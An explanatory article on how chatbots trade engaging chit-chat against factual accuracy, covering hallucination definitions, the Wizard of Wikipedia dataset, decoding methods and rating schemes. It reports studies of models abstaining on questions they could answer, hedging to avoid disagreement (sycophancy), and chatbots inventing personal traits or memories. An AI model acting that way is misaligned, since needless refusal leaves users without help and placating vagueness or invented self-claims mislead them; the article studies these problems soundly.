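# Engaging or accurate: how chatbots balance chit-chat with knowledge

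## What counts as engaging and what counts as accurate

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Some people use one for company, others for information, and many want both in the same conversation. Suppose a user writes, "I just got a husky puppy." The chatbot could answer, "That's nice!" or "The Siberian Husky is a medium-sized working sled dog with a thick double coat." It could also answer, "Congratulations! Has it started howling yet? Huskies howl more than they bark, and they're good at getting under fences, so check yours before you let the puppy out alone."

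"That's nice!" is what researchers call a generic reply, one that fits almost any context. The sentence about the double coat is correct but doesn't respond to the owner's good news. The reply about howling and fences responds to the news and adds two facts the owner can use this week. Getting a chatbot to produce replies like that one means making it both engaging and accurate, and each quality needs its own definition and test.

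### Engaging

Chit-chat is open-ended social conversation with no task to complete and no facts the reply must supply. In a knowledge-intensive conversation, a good reply depends on specific facts that somebody could look up. "My puppy just ate some grapes, is that bad?" is knowledge-intensive. The husky announcement is chit-chat, though a few facts improve the reply.

Success is much harder to define in chit-chat than in a task. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2020) compares a social chatbot with a ticket-booking bot. The booking bot succeeds if it gathers the necessary details and books the ticket in few turns. The social bot is meant to keep people engaged over the long term, which it can do by entertaining, recommending or comforting, whichever suits the moment. No formula measures this, so researchers ask people to rate engagingness,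 which is how much they like a reply or a conversation and want it to go on.

Engagingness is different from how long people talk to a bot. The Alexa Prize, a competition for social bots that began in 2016, set a target of at least 20 minutes of conversation. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, object that the length and frequency of conversations measure a bot's power to create "a sticky habit", not the quality of the talk. They also call engagingness necessary but insufficient. Their example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that may well have engaged people, but in a way that forced Microsoft to remove it.

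### Accurate, and compared with what

Factuality is whether the statements in a reply are true. Attribution is whether a given source, which may be wrong, supports them.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned attribution into a test that a person can apply. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*." In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The reader first expands this reply into a full statement, "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." The passage gives his date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date, November 1968, but not his age. The statement still passes because the reader can work out his age with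 simple arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the statement is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate check.

So a reply can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported but false. If the chatbot's only source is a passage about the husky's coat, the remark about howling is true but unsupported. If the source is instead a pet-shop page that wrongly lists the adult husky's weight as 100 pounds, a reply that repeats the figure is fully supported but false, since adults weigh roughly 35 to 60 pounds.

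True but unsupported statements are common. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 news summaries written by the language model BART. The articles directly supported 68% of these details. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which was correct and probably helped the reader. The percentages do not carry over to chatbots, because they come from news summaries by a single older model. They do show that treating unsupported details as false can be wrong about half the time.

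### The trouble with "hallucination"

Loosely, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support. Combining these two criteria has caused a great deal of confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the term came to cover both. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the document did not support, true or not. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. As models began answering questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors too.

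In one example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on question answering might call it correct.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as accurate. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports no consensus on whether a summary may add true facts from outside the document. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) still finds no single working definition of hallucination and offers its own, an unhedged statement that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025),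 a survey, uses "hallucination" for both factuality errors and faithfulness errors. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, instead reserves "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge and "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the model's training data.

The definitions classify the howling remark differently. The chatbot has only the passage about the coat, and it adds, truly, that huskies howl. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) counts this as a hallucination because it cannot be verified from the passage, even though it is true. Cao and colleagues would call it a harmless factual hallucination. Under the expert-based definition, a vet could quickly confirm it. Under the *HalluLens* definition, it is presumably not a hallucination, since the training data of any large model will include pages about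 huskies.

Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to declare what it takes as the truth, what the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. A model then hallucinates if at least one claim in its output is false by that declared standard. These declarations are worth looking for when reading that a product "reduces hallucinations by 40%". But the definition unifies earlier ones less than Liu and colleagues suggest. They mark a claim that the standard cannot settle as "unknown", and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. Most of what summarisation researchers call extrinsic hallucinations are unknown in this sense, so they are not counted unless the evaluator also declares the source complete, meaning that anything missing from it is false.

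### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce a reply, the program feeds in the conversation so far, picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply ends. Write *x* for the conversation, *e* for any passage that comes with it, and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then

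p(y₁ … yₙ | x, e) = p(y₁ | x, e) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, e) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x, e)

Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of general text, which is pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection of the kind of text they want from it, such as good conversations. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, for example, fine-tuned two publicly available models, GPT-2 and T5, by minimising the usual loss:

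L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, e)

Here the y's are the tokens of the reply that a human wrote. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens a higher probability. It doesn't measure whether the reply is true or whether anybody enjoyed it. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the same mixture of fact, opinion and anecdote that the human conversations contain.

Retrieval supplies *e* by finding passages that look relevant, from an encyclopaedia or the web, and adding them to the model's input so that the model can base its reply on them. Without retrieval, the facts in a reply have to come from what pre-training left in the model's parameters. Older papers also use "retrieval model" to mean a chatbot that picks its whole reply from a stock of human-written ones, as Huang and colleagues describe. Such a chatbot cannot mention anything that happened after its makers assembled the stock.

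### Wizard of Wikipedia

Much of the early research on mixing facts into conversation relies on one dataset. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), at Facebook AI Research, wanted examples of people chatting knowledgeably, with a record of which knowledge they had used. They paired crowd workers and gave the partners different roles. The apprentice was a curious learner who could say anything and was asked to go into depth on a topic while keeping the conversation fun. The wizard was eager to discuss the topic and could see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not.

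The topics came from Persona-Chat, an earlier chit-chat dataset for which crowd workers invented short character sketches with lines such as "I recently got a cat". Annotators matched these lines to Wikipedia articles, except for those they couldn't match, such as "I am witty". This produced 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

One partner picked a topic and spoke first. After each apprentice message, a simple search engine looked for articles that matched words and short phrases from the last two turns. It showed the wizard the first paragraph of each of the top seven articles and the first ten sentences of the topic's own article, about 61 candidate sentences per turn. The wizard clicked on one sentence, or on "no sentence used" (only 6.2% of cases), and then typed a reply. The instructions were not to parrot the text and to present it in a fun and engaging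 way if possible. Either partner could end the chat after each had taken at least four or five turns.

Dinan and colleagues collected 22,311 dialogues this way, with 201,999 turns, about nine per dialogue. They held back some for testing, including a set on 58 topics absent from the training data, to see how a model handles unfamiliar subjects. The sentence the wizard clicked became the "gold" knowledge for that turn. Many later experiments give the model this sentence directly, so they test how well it writes the reply but not how well it finds the fact.

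The setup made people more factual. Dinan and colleagues measured the word overlap between each speaker's turns and the opening of the topic's Wikipedia article, on a scale from 0 to 100. Wizards scored about 43 and apprentices 23. Ordinary pairs, who chatted about a topic without access to Wikipedia, scored about 11 and often used the topic as an icebreaker before drifting into small talk.

But the wizards were still people having a chat. One wrote that the first Tour de France took place in 1903 "to increase newspaper sales of all things". This is close to an ideal reply because the clicked sentence supports it and the aside sounds human. Another clicked on a sentence identifying the San Antonio Spurs as a professional basketball team, then told a story about watching them from box seats that belonged to a girlfriend's father, with a fajita buffet. The sentence supports almost none of this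 story. Rashkin and colleagues, who reprint both exchanges, found that 44% of the wizards' replies in the training data used the first person. An automatic classifier judged that the clicked sentence fully supported only 23% of the replies.

In a manual check by Dziri and colleagues, two linguists found unsupported content in 62% of 200 wizard replies. In 19.7% the whole reply lacked support, and in 42.3% unsupported content was mixed with supported material. Crowd workers who read 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4%. These figures do not measure how often the wizards told falsehoods, because the definition of hallucination included opinions and experiences, which made up about half of the unsupported replies. But a model trained on these replies can learn to make the same claims about itself. "I love dogs, too!" is a friendly, honest reply from a dog lover to the owner of a new husky, but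 a fine-tuned chatbot would be inventing a trait by saying it.

### Why the two goals might conflict

Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, describe "two fundamental, yet often competing constraints" on a reply that draws on a source. The reply has to respond to what the other person has just said, and the source has to support it. A reply can easily satisfy either constraint by ignoring the other. Dinan and colleagues had already pointed out that a model could display knowledge by copying Wikipedia without engaging anybody.

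In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a person writes that growing up as a redhead was tough but that things are getting better. A version of T5 steered towards its evidence, a sentence on how common red hair is, replied, "red hair occurs naturally in 1-2% of the human population." The evidence fully supports this reply, but it is an insensitive thing to say to someone who has just confided in you.

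Engagement and accuracy conflict partly because sympathy, opinions and stories make a person good company but mostly have no source to cite, so a strict demand for support leaves little room for them. The judges may also contribute to the conflict, because someone enjoying a conversation has little reason to stop and look things up, and a confident invention can please them as much as a fact.

Still, whether engagingness and accuracy conflict needs testing. Roller and colleagues list knowledge as one of the things that make a conversation engaging, and among models that wrote their own replies, people in the Wizard of Wikipedia study preferred those that could draw on Wikipedia. The redhead reply could have come from crude steering alone. To show a real trade-off, researchers have to improve one quality, see the other decline, and find no better method that recovers both, since such a method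 would show that the first one caused the loss.

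## Keeping replies from turning generic

The first neural chatbots learned from millions of human exchanges, but their replies were dull. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles and asked it, "How old are you?" Its top-ranked answer was "I don't know", followed by "I'm fine", "I'm all right" and "I'm not sure". Actual ages, such as "Twenty-five", ranked lower.

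The model's generic replies can't be fully explained by how often film characters say "I don't know". The phrase appears in 0.45% of the training sentences, yet four stock lines, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output. Something between the data and the output made a common reply much more common.

### Why the likeliest reply is a bland one

In the earlier example of the new husky's owner, a model might give "That's nice!" a probability of 0.15, because it fits nearly any announcement. (These numbers are invented.) It might give 0.05 to "Has it started howling yet?" and 0.05 to each of sixteen other specific replies, on topics such as the puppy's name, the shedding and the state of the garden. Together the seventeen specific replies have 85% of the probability, so the model has correctly learned that a person would probably say something specific. But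 a program that must output the most likely reply will output "That's nice!" every time, because it is three times as likely as any other reply.

The chatbots of 2015 used beam search to look for the likeliest reply. This method builds replies token by token, keeps a fixed number of the likeliest partial replies at each step (200 in one experiment) and returns the likeliest finished one. It is also common in machine translation, where good translations of the same sentence tend to resemble each other. Good replies in conversation vary much more, and each has only a small probability.

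### Comparing a reply with its usual frequency

The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed is to ask how much likelier the message makes the reply than it would otherwise be. This is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. With *x* for the message and *y* for the reply:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is the probability of the reply when the model isn't given the message. Suppose "That's nice!" has a probability of 0.15 both overall and after the husky news, so the ratio is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0. "Has it started howling yet?" has a probability of 0.05 after the husky news but only 0.0005 overall, so the ratio is 100 and the logarithm is 4.6. Choosing by likelihood gives the first reply, while choosing by PMI gives the second.

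By Bayes' theorem the ratio also equals p(x | y) / p(x), so a reply with high PMI helps you guess the message. You could guess from the howling question that somebody has a new dog, but you couldn't guess the message from "That's nice!"

Li and colleagues borrowed the idea from speech recognition, where engineers had used "maximum mutual information" since the 1980s. They also softened it, because pure PMI favours anything rare, including gibberish. Their score has a dial, λ:

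score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

With λ at 0 this is plain likelihood, and with λ at 1 it is PMI. Adding a garbled reply to the invented example shows why values between 0 and 1 are useful.

| Reply | p(y given x) | p(y) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice!" | 0.15 | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.95 | 0 |
| "Has it started howling yet?" | 0.05 | 0.0005 | −3.00 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
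| "Husky the the fence howl" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | −9.21 | −1.15 | 6.9 |

With λ at 0.5, the sensible question scores highest. In real models, though, some replies were still ungrammatical with λ below 1, so Li and colleagues tried two workarounds. The first penalises only the first few words, on the grounds that the opening largely determines the rest of a reply and that the grammar tends to break down later. The second has the ordinary model write a long list of candidates, then reorders them using another model that predicts the message from the reply. Reordering doesn't help if every candidate is dull.

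Both methods apply only when the system chooses a reply, so they can be adjusted without retraining the main model. On Twitter conversations, reordering candidate replies raised the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.107 to 0.270. Crowd workers who compared replies to 1,000 messages preferred the reordered ones by a modest margin. However, Li and colleagues had told them to favour replies that were more specific to the message, so this preference is weaker evidence than it looks.

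The replies themselves were mixed. To "How come you never say it?" the ordinary model answered "I don't know", and the PMI-style model answered "Because I don't want to hurt you". To "I'm losing my grip", the PMI-style model answered "I'm the only one in the world", which is distinctive and nearly as useless as the reply it replaced. Asked its age, the new model offered "Twenty-eight". PMI measures whether a reply belongs with its message, and an invented age belongs there as well as a real one does. (A later variant, conditional mutual information, measures how much a reply owes to a supplied fact.)

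### Turning specificity up by hand

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues gave a small chatbot a control for how specific its replies were. The chatbot talked in the style of Persona-Chat, a dataset in which each speaker plays an invented character. The researchers measured a word's specificity by its rarity, taking the logarithm of the number of replies in the dataset divided by the number containing that word, then rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1.

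Researchers have tried two ways to control how specific a chatbot's replies are. Weighted decoding adds a bonus for rare words to the score of each possible next word, and a developer can change the size of the bonus without retraining the model. Conditional training labels each reply in the training data with one of ten specificity levels and teaches the model to write at the level it is given.

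When a user wrote, "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment," the chatbot with no bonus answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a bonus weight of 3, it added, "How long have you been studying?" At 7 it replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a string of fragments from several languages. Replies from conditional training varied less, from "Sounds like you are a great person!" to "That sounds like a rewarding career!", but they all made sense.

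More than 100 crowd workers then chatted with each of 28 versions and rated the conversations. Engagingness peaked at a weight of 4, which made the chatbot about as specific as the people in the dataset. Raters found this version more engaging and a better listener than the same model without the bonus, but less fluent and less sensible. Ratings of interestingness rose less than See and colleagues expected, so they showed new raters pairs of conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting. The version with a weight of 6 beat the one without a bonus 84.1% of the time, the version with a weight of 4 won 75.5% and the conditionally trained one 56.2%. The difference seems to have been clearer when raters compared chatbots directly than when they rated them separately.

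Raters said they chose the chatbots partly because they "describe their life in more detail". Everybody in Persona-Chat is playing a character, so nobody was deceived. Outside that role-play, the same improvement would give a chatbot more detailed false memories, and none of the study's ratings would have measured this.

Stopping the chatbot from repeating itself improved every rating by a wide margin, and helped more than making its replies specific. The most engaging version controlled repetition and asked a question in about two-thirds of its turns. It was rated as engaging as a competition winner trained on roughly twelve times as much data. This is encouraging for accuracy, because a question like "Has it started howling yet?" is lively but asserts almost nothing. See and colleagues warn, however, that Persona-Chat tells people to get to know each other, and that constant questions may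 become tiresome in ordinary life.

In the same study, See and colleagues also tried to make replies more relevant to the user's last message. When they read 100 examples, they found that one setting ignored the user less often. But crowd workers rated it a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 on a four-point scale. See and colleagues suspect that crowd workers forgive a bland, irrelevant reply more readily than a slightly odd one. If so, a developer who relies only on these ratings will drift back towards generic replies such as "That's nice!"

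### Sampling, and a better model

Another way out is to stop hunting for the likeliest reply and draw one at random, in proportion to its probability. In the invented example, this would produce a specific reply 85% of the time. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, used a version of this for Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Their method draws 20 replies at random and keeps the likeliest of them. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts the draw. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, the probability of drawing it is

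pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a low temperature, a chatbot mostly picks common words. Raising the temperature makes it more likely to pick rarer words, such as names, but also wrong ones.

With beam search, the model gave ten replies to "Why do you like the ocean?", all variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean" or "Why don't you like the ocean?" Sampling produced "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in" and the liveliest reply, a longer, invented story about having moved to Hawaii a year ago to study marine biology.

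Keeping the likeliest of 20 draws brings back some of the old preference for bland replies. In the invented example, at least one of 20 draws would be "That's nice!" about 96% of the time, and the ranking would then choose it. The method works only if no stock phrase is that probable, which depends partly on the quality of the model. Adiwardana and colleagues compared many versions of Meena by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts human text it has not seen (lower is better). The better a version predicted human replies, the more sensible and specific raters found its own replies. All these versions were trained with the same basic goal, predicting the next token, so that goal can't be the only cause of dull replies. Weak models and the search for a single best reply must also contribute.

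### GenericBot

To show how badly a rating scheme can go wrong, Adiwardana and colleagues built a deliberately dull chatbot, GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They ran it on 1,477 short conversational openings. Crowd workers first judged whether each reply made sense, and were told to mark down anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific or could serve in dozens of other conversations. A reply that didn't make sense counted as not specific.

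The sensibleness score is the percentage of replies that pass the first question, and the specificity score is the percentage that pass the second. Their mean is the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

DialoGPT, a Microsoft research chatbot with 762 million parameters, scored lower on sensibleness alone than a program that uses only two phrases. The comparison was somewhat unfair. Microsoft had designed DialoGPT to avoid blandness by reordering its candidate replies with the backward model that Li and colleagues introduced, but had not released that part, so Adiwardana and colleagues ran DialoGPT without it.

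GenericBot does well on sensibleness because scores for fluency or good sense only penalize mistakes, and an empty reply contains very little that could be wrong. Suppose a chatbot can either say "I don't know", which raters accept 70% of the time, or attempt a specific reply that makes sense with probability *q*. If sensibleness is the only score, the specific reply scores higher on average only when *q* is above 0.70. DialoGPT's replies made sense 62% of the time, so it would have scored higher by always saying "I don't know". Under SSA, which averages sensibleness and specificity, "I don't know" scores 0.35 on average, while the specific reply averages *q* because it gets full marks on both when it makes sense. The specific reply therefore scores higher on average whenever *q* is above 0.35.

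People talking to each other scored 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity, a sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) of 86%. The full version of Meena reached an SSA of 79%. People are generic about a quarter of the time, so aiming for 100% specificity would be a mistake.

SSA has its own weaknesses. Raters agreed on specificity only 66% of the time. A chatbot that was always sensible but never specific would score 50%, about the same as DialoGPT. More seriously for accuracy, the raters' guidance gave "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" as an example of a good reply to "I love tennis." A chatbot that says this is making a false statement about itself, yet the reply earns full marks. Raters were told to reject factual errors, but this helps only if they notice them.

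*LaMDA* (2022), which describes Google's next chatbot, reports that rating replies for sensibleness and specificity was no longer enough as models improved. It adds a rating for interestingness and a separate one for whether known sources support the replies.

### What is left of the problem in large models

Large language models rarely answer "ok" to everything, but in small talk they can be too specific. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of robots that make small talk, found that replies grew longer and more specific as conversations went on, and that some were dead ends that left people unsure how to continue. Specificity in that study is closer to the amount of detail, and more of it did not make conversation easier.

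The sameness shows up when you compare replies across conversations. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, so that two texts with similar meanings get a similarity score close to 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

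Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison for the 0.8 similarity score was with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally score near zero. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs still did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Their own data also show concentration, with 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models comparing it to a river.

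Neither study compared models with people on the same requests. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett did so with standard creativity tests and found the models' answers much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure.

Whether chatbots' replies are becoming more alike depends on what you measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that the average embedding distance between different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared texts on 25 measures, including wording, layout and the way replies open and close. Between 2024 and 2026, models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, but each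 model's own answers became more alike on 17 of 22. These results are compatible if models are converging on the same ideas while each expresses them in an increasingly consistent style of its own. Someone who uses one chatbot every day would mostly notice that its replies are written in the same style.

The sympathetic reply may be the closest modern equivalent of "That's nice!" Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to people who had posted on Reddit looking for support. They labelled each phrase by its function, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice, and looked for recurring sequences. One template runs from paraphrase and validation to advice and information, then alternates between reassurance and more advice. It fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from three models and 40% of those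 by hired people with a psychology background. Because the researchers had built the template on those same replies, they also tested it on newer models and new posts, where it fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments by Reddit users.

Raters still found the models' replies more empathic than the hired writers', at about 4.2 to 3.7. The replies would also pass the SSA test for specificity, because nearly all of them paraphrase the user's situation, but their structure would suit thousands of other conversations. Users sometimes notice this. In *MATE* (2025), a participant who had been confiding in GPT-4o complained that it was "picking keywords from what I said" and returning surface-level empathy. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a smaller version of GPT-4o often responded to disclosures of suicidal thoughts with a stock apology and a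 suggestion to see a professional.

Replies turn generic partly because of how developers finish these models. After pre-training, they usually train on human preferences between pairs of replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer the reply to which a model without this training already gives a higher probability, even when both replies are equally correct. Training on those choices rewards the conventional answer, and because it changes the model itself, sampling can't easily undo the effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work showing that temperature does not restore the lost variety. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with a sampling method designed for diversity, which reduced near-duplicates but still left 81% of answer pairs with a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer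 and colleagues did reliably raise the measured variety by changing the prompt, so with a large model it makes sense to try that before adjusting the temperature.

### Telling an honest "I don't know" from an evasive one

The owner from the first example now writes, "My puppy just ate some grapes, is that bad?" One chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, every dog is different." Another replies, "Grapes can poison dogs. I don't know how many it would take to harm yours, and vets haven't established a safe amount, so call one now." Both chatbots admit they don't know something, but the first one's reply would fit almost any question about a dog. The second reply would pass a test of specificity because it states what the chatbot doesn't know and tells the owner what to do about it.

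Some evasive replies are attempts to avoid friction. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) counted hedging and emphatic words in models' replies to unpopular opinions, and found that models used noticeably less committal language when they disagreed than when they agreed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, forbids "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. How well a model follows this rule needs testing.

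Abstention, declining to answer for lack of certainty, is honest only if the model lacks the answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) checks this by putting the questions to the model before teaching it to abstain. Questions the original model gets right count as known, and the rest as unknown. The trained model should keep answering the known questions and decline the unknown ones. A chatbot that says "I don't know" to everything, as GenericBot would, handles the unknown questions correctly but fails on the known ones.

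Models sometimes decline questions they can answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models answered about 66% of them correctly.

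Ling and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as proof that the models could answer all along. If a model could answer about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest, getting half of those right, it would score about 66%. So roughly a third of these abstentions were unwarranted, and in the rest the model may have been unable to answer. This fits with the models' written reasoning, which reached the correct answer in about 41% of the abstentions before the model gave "Unknown" as its final answer.

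The wording of an "I don't know" reply is a poor guide to whether the model was right to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 such replies from models trained under a penalty for wrong answers. Some suggested that the model could have solved the puzzle with more time, while in others the model had reached a real contradiction and stopped. But the explanations looked much the same whether the model had avoided an error or skipped a question that models under a lighter penalty often got right.

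## Bringing in a fact without sounding like an encyclopaedia

In a 2018 Wizard of Wikipedia test, a person told a chatbot that they were looking for a showerhead with more water pressure. In its second reply the chatbot wrote, "the ancient greeks were the first people to have showers." The person played along, saying they knew the Greeks were good for something. The chatbot went on to say that the original showers were neither indoors nor man-made, and then talked about moving fresh and waste water by hand.

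Dinan and colleagues had trained this chatbot to play the wizard. At each turn it picked one sentence from the Wikipedia passages a search had found, then wrote a reply with that sentence in its input. The facts it offered were all about showers, but none would help someone buy a showerhead.

The researchers tested this chatbot alongside three others and some human partners. Crowd workers picked a topic, chatted for three to five turns and rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured each partner's word overlap with Wikipedia, the score on which the wizards had reached about 43. They called it Wiki F1. If *P* is the share of the partner's words that also occur in the first ten sentences of the topic's article, and *R* is the share of the words in those sentences that the partner used, then

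F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a chatbot writes 60 words in a conversation, the ten sentences contain 200 words, and 30 words match. Then *P* is 0.5, *R* is 0.15 and F1 is 0.23, or 23 on the 0 to 100 scale the researchers used.

| Partner | Rating, familiar topics | Wiki F1, familiar topics | Rating, new topics | Wiki F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.13 | 11.1 | 4.34 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval chatbot, no knowledge | 3.33 | 19.8 | 3.12 | 13.7 |
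| Retrieval chatbot, with knowledge | 3.43 | 23.4 | 3.14 | 16.3 |
| Generative chatbot, no knowledge | 2.11 | 15.3 | 2.54 | 10.1 |
| Generative chatbot, with knowledge | 2.92 | 30.0 | 2.93 | 26.2 |

Familiar topics are those that appeared in the training data. The retrieval chatbots picked whole replies from the training conversations, while the generative ones wrote their own.

People were the best-liked partners and overlapped least with Wikipedia on familiar topics. The showerhead chatbot, in the last row, overlapped most and scored 2.92. The other rows don't support the idea that facts spoil a conversation. Without knowledge, the generative chatbot scored 2.11, so access to Wikipedia raised its rating by 0.81, a statistically significant gain. Knowledge made no significant difference to the retrieval chatbots' ratings.

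Some of that 0.81 may have little to do with knowledge. The generative chatbot without Wikipedia tended to repeat itself, as in "cookies are made of flour, oil, oil, and oil". The version with Wikipedia repeated itself far less, because it copied long stretches of well-written text. See and colleagues found that fixing repetition alone raised every rating by a wide margin, so the raters here may have been rewarding fluent sentences as much as interesting facts. Wiki F1 can't rule this out, because it counts shared words, and a reply that gets a date wrong scores almost as high as a correct one.

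Copying text also made the chatbot a poor conversational partner. When someone recalled going to the circus as a child, it answered "that's great!" and defined entertainment. It often said "I don't know, but I do know that" and then quoted Wikipedia. Dinan and colleagues write that it was sometimes a "selfish conversationalist" that supplied information without inviting a response.

In *Human-like informative conversations*, Paranjape and Manning (2021) studied how people bring facts into conversation, using part of Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls in which researchers paired speakers and suggested a topic, such as books or holidays. Paranjape and Manning marked the turns that contained specific knowledge, meaning knowledge that somebody could look up but that isn't widely known. For those turns they recorded how much detail the speaker gave, how the speaker acknowledged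 the other person and moved to the new information, and what form the information took, all of which a chatbot's developer also has to decide.

### Whether to offer a fact at all

Of the 408 turns that Paranjape and Manning annotated, 111 (27%) contained specific knowledge. These turns were long and accounted for 56% of the words. The wizards in the 2018 dataset, by contrast, used no Wikipedia sentence in only 6.2% of their replies. A model that learns from those replies sees very few examples of a speaker replying without a fact, so it learns to bring one in whenever it speaks.

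The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 27% covers both speakers on the telephone, while the 6.2% covers only the wizards, who had instructions to inform their partners. Even if the apprentices had never offered a fact, sentences from Wikipedia would have accompanied about 47% of all turns. Wizards also didn't always use the sentence they clicked on, as the wizard with the basketball story showed. And Paranjape and Manning left out calls on subjective or personal topics, so the share of knowledge in ordinary small talk may be lower than 27%. The contrast is still large enough to matter for training. Paranjape and Manning suggest letting people talk without snippets in front of them, then matching what they said to sources afterwards.

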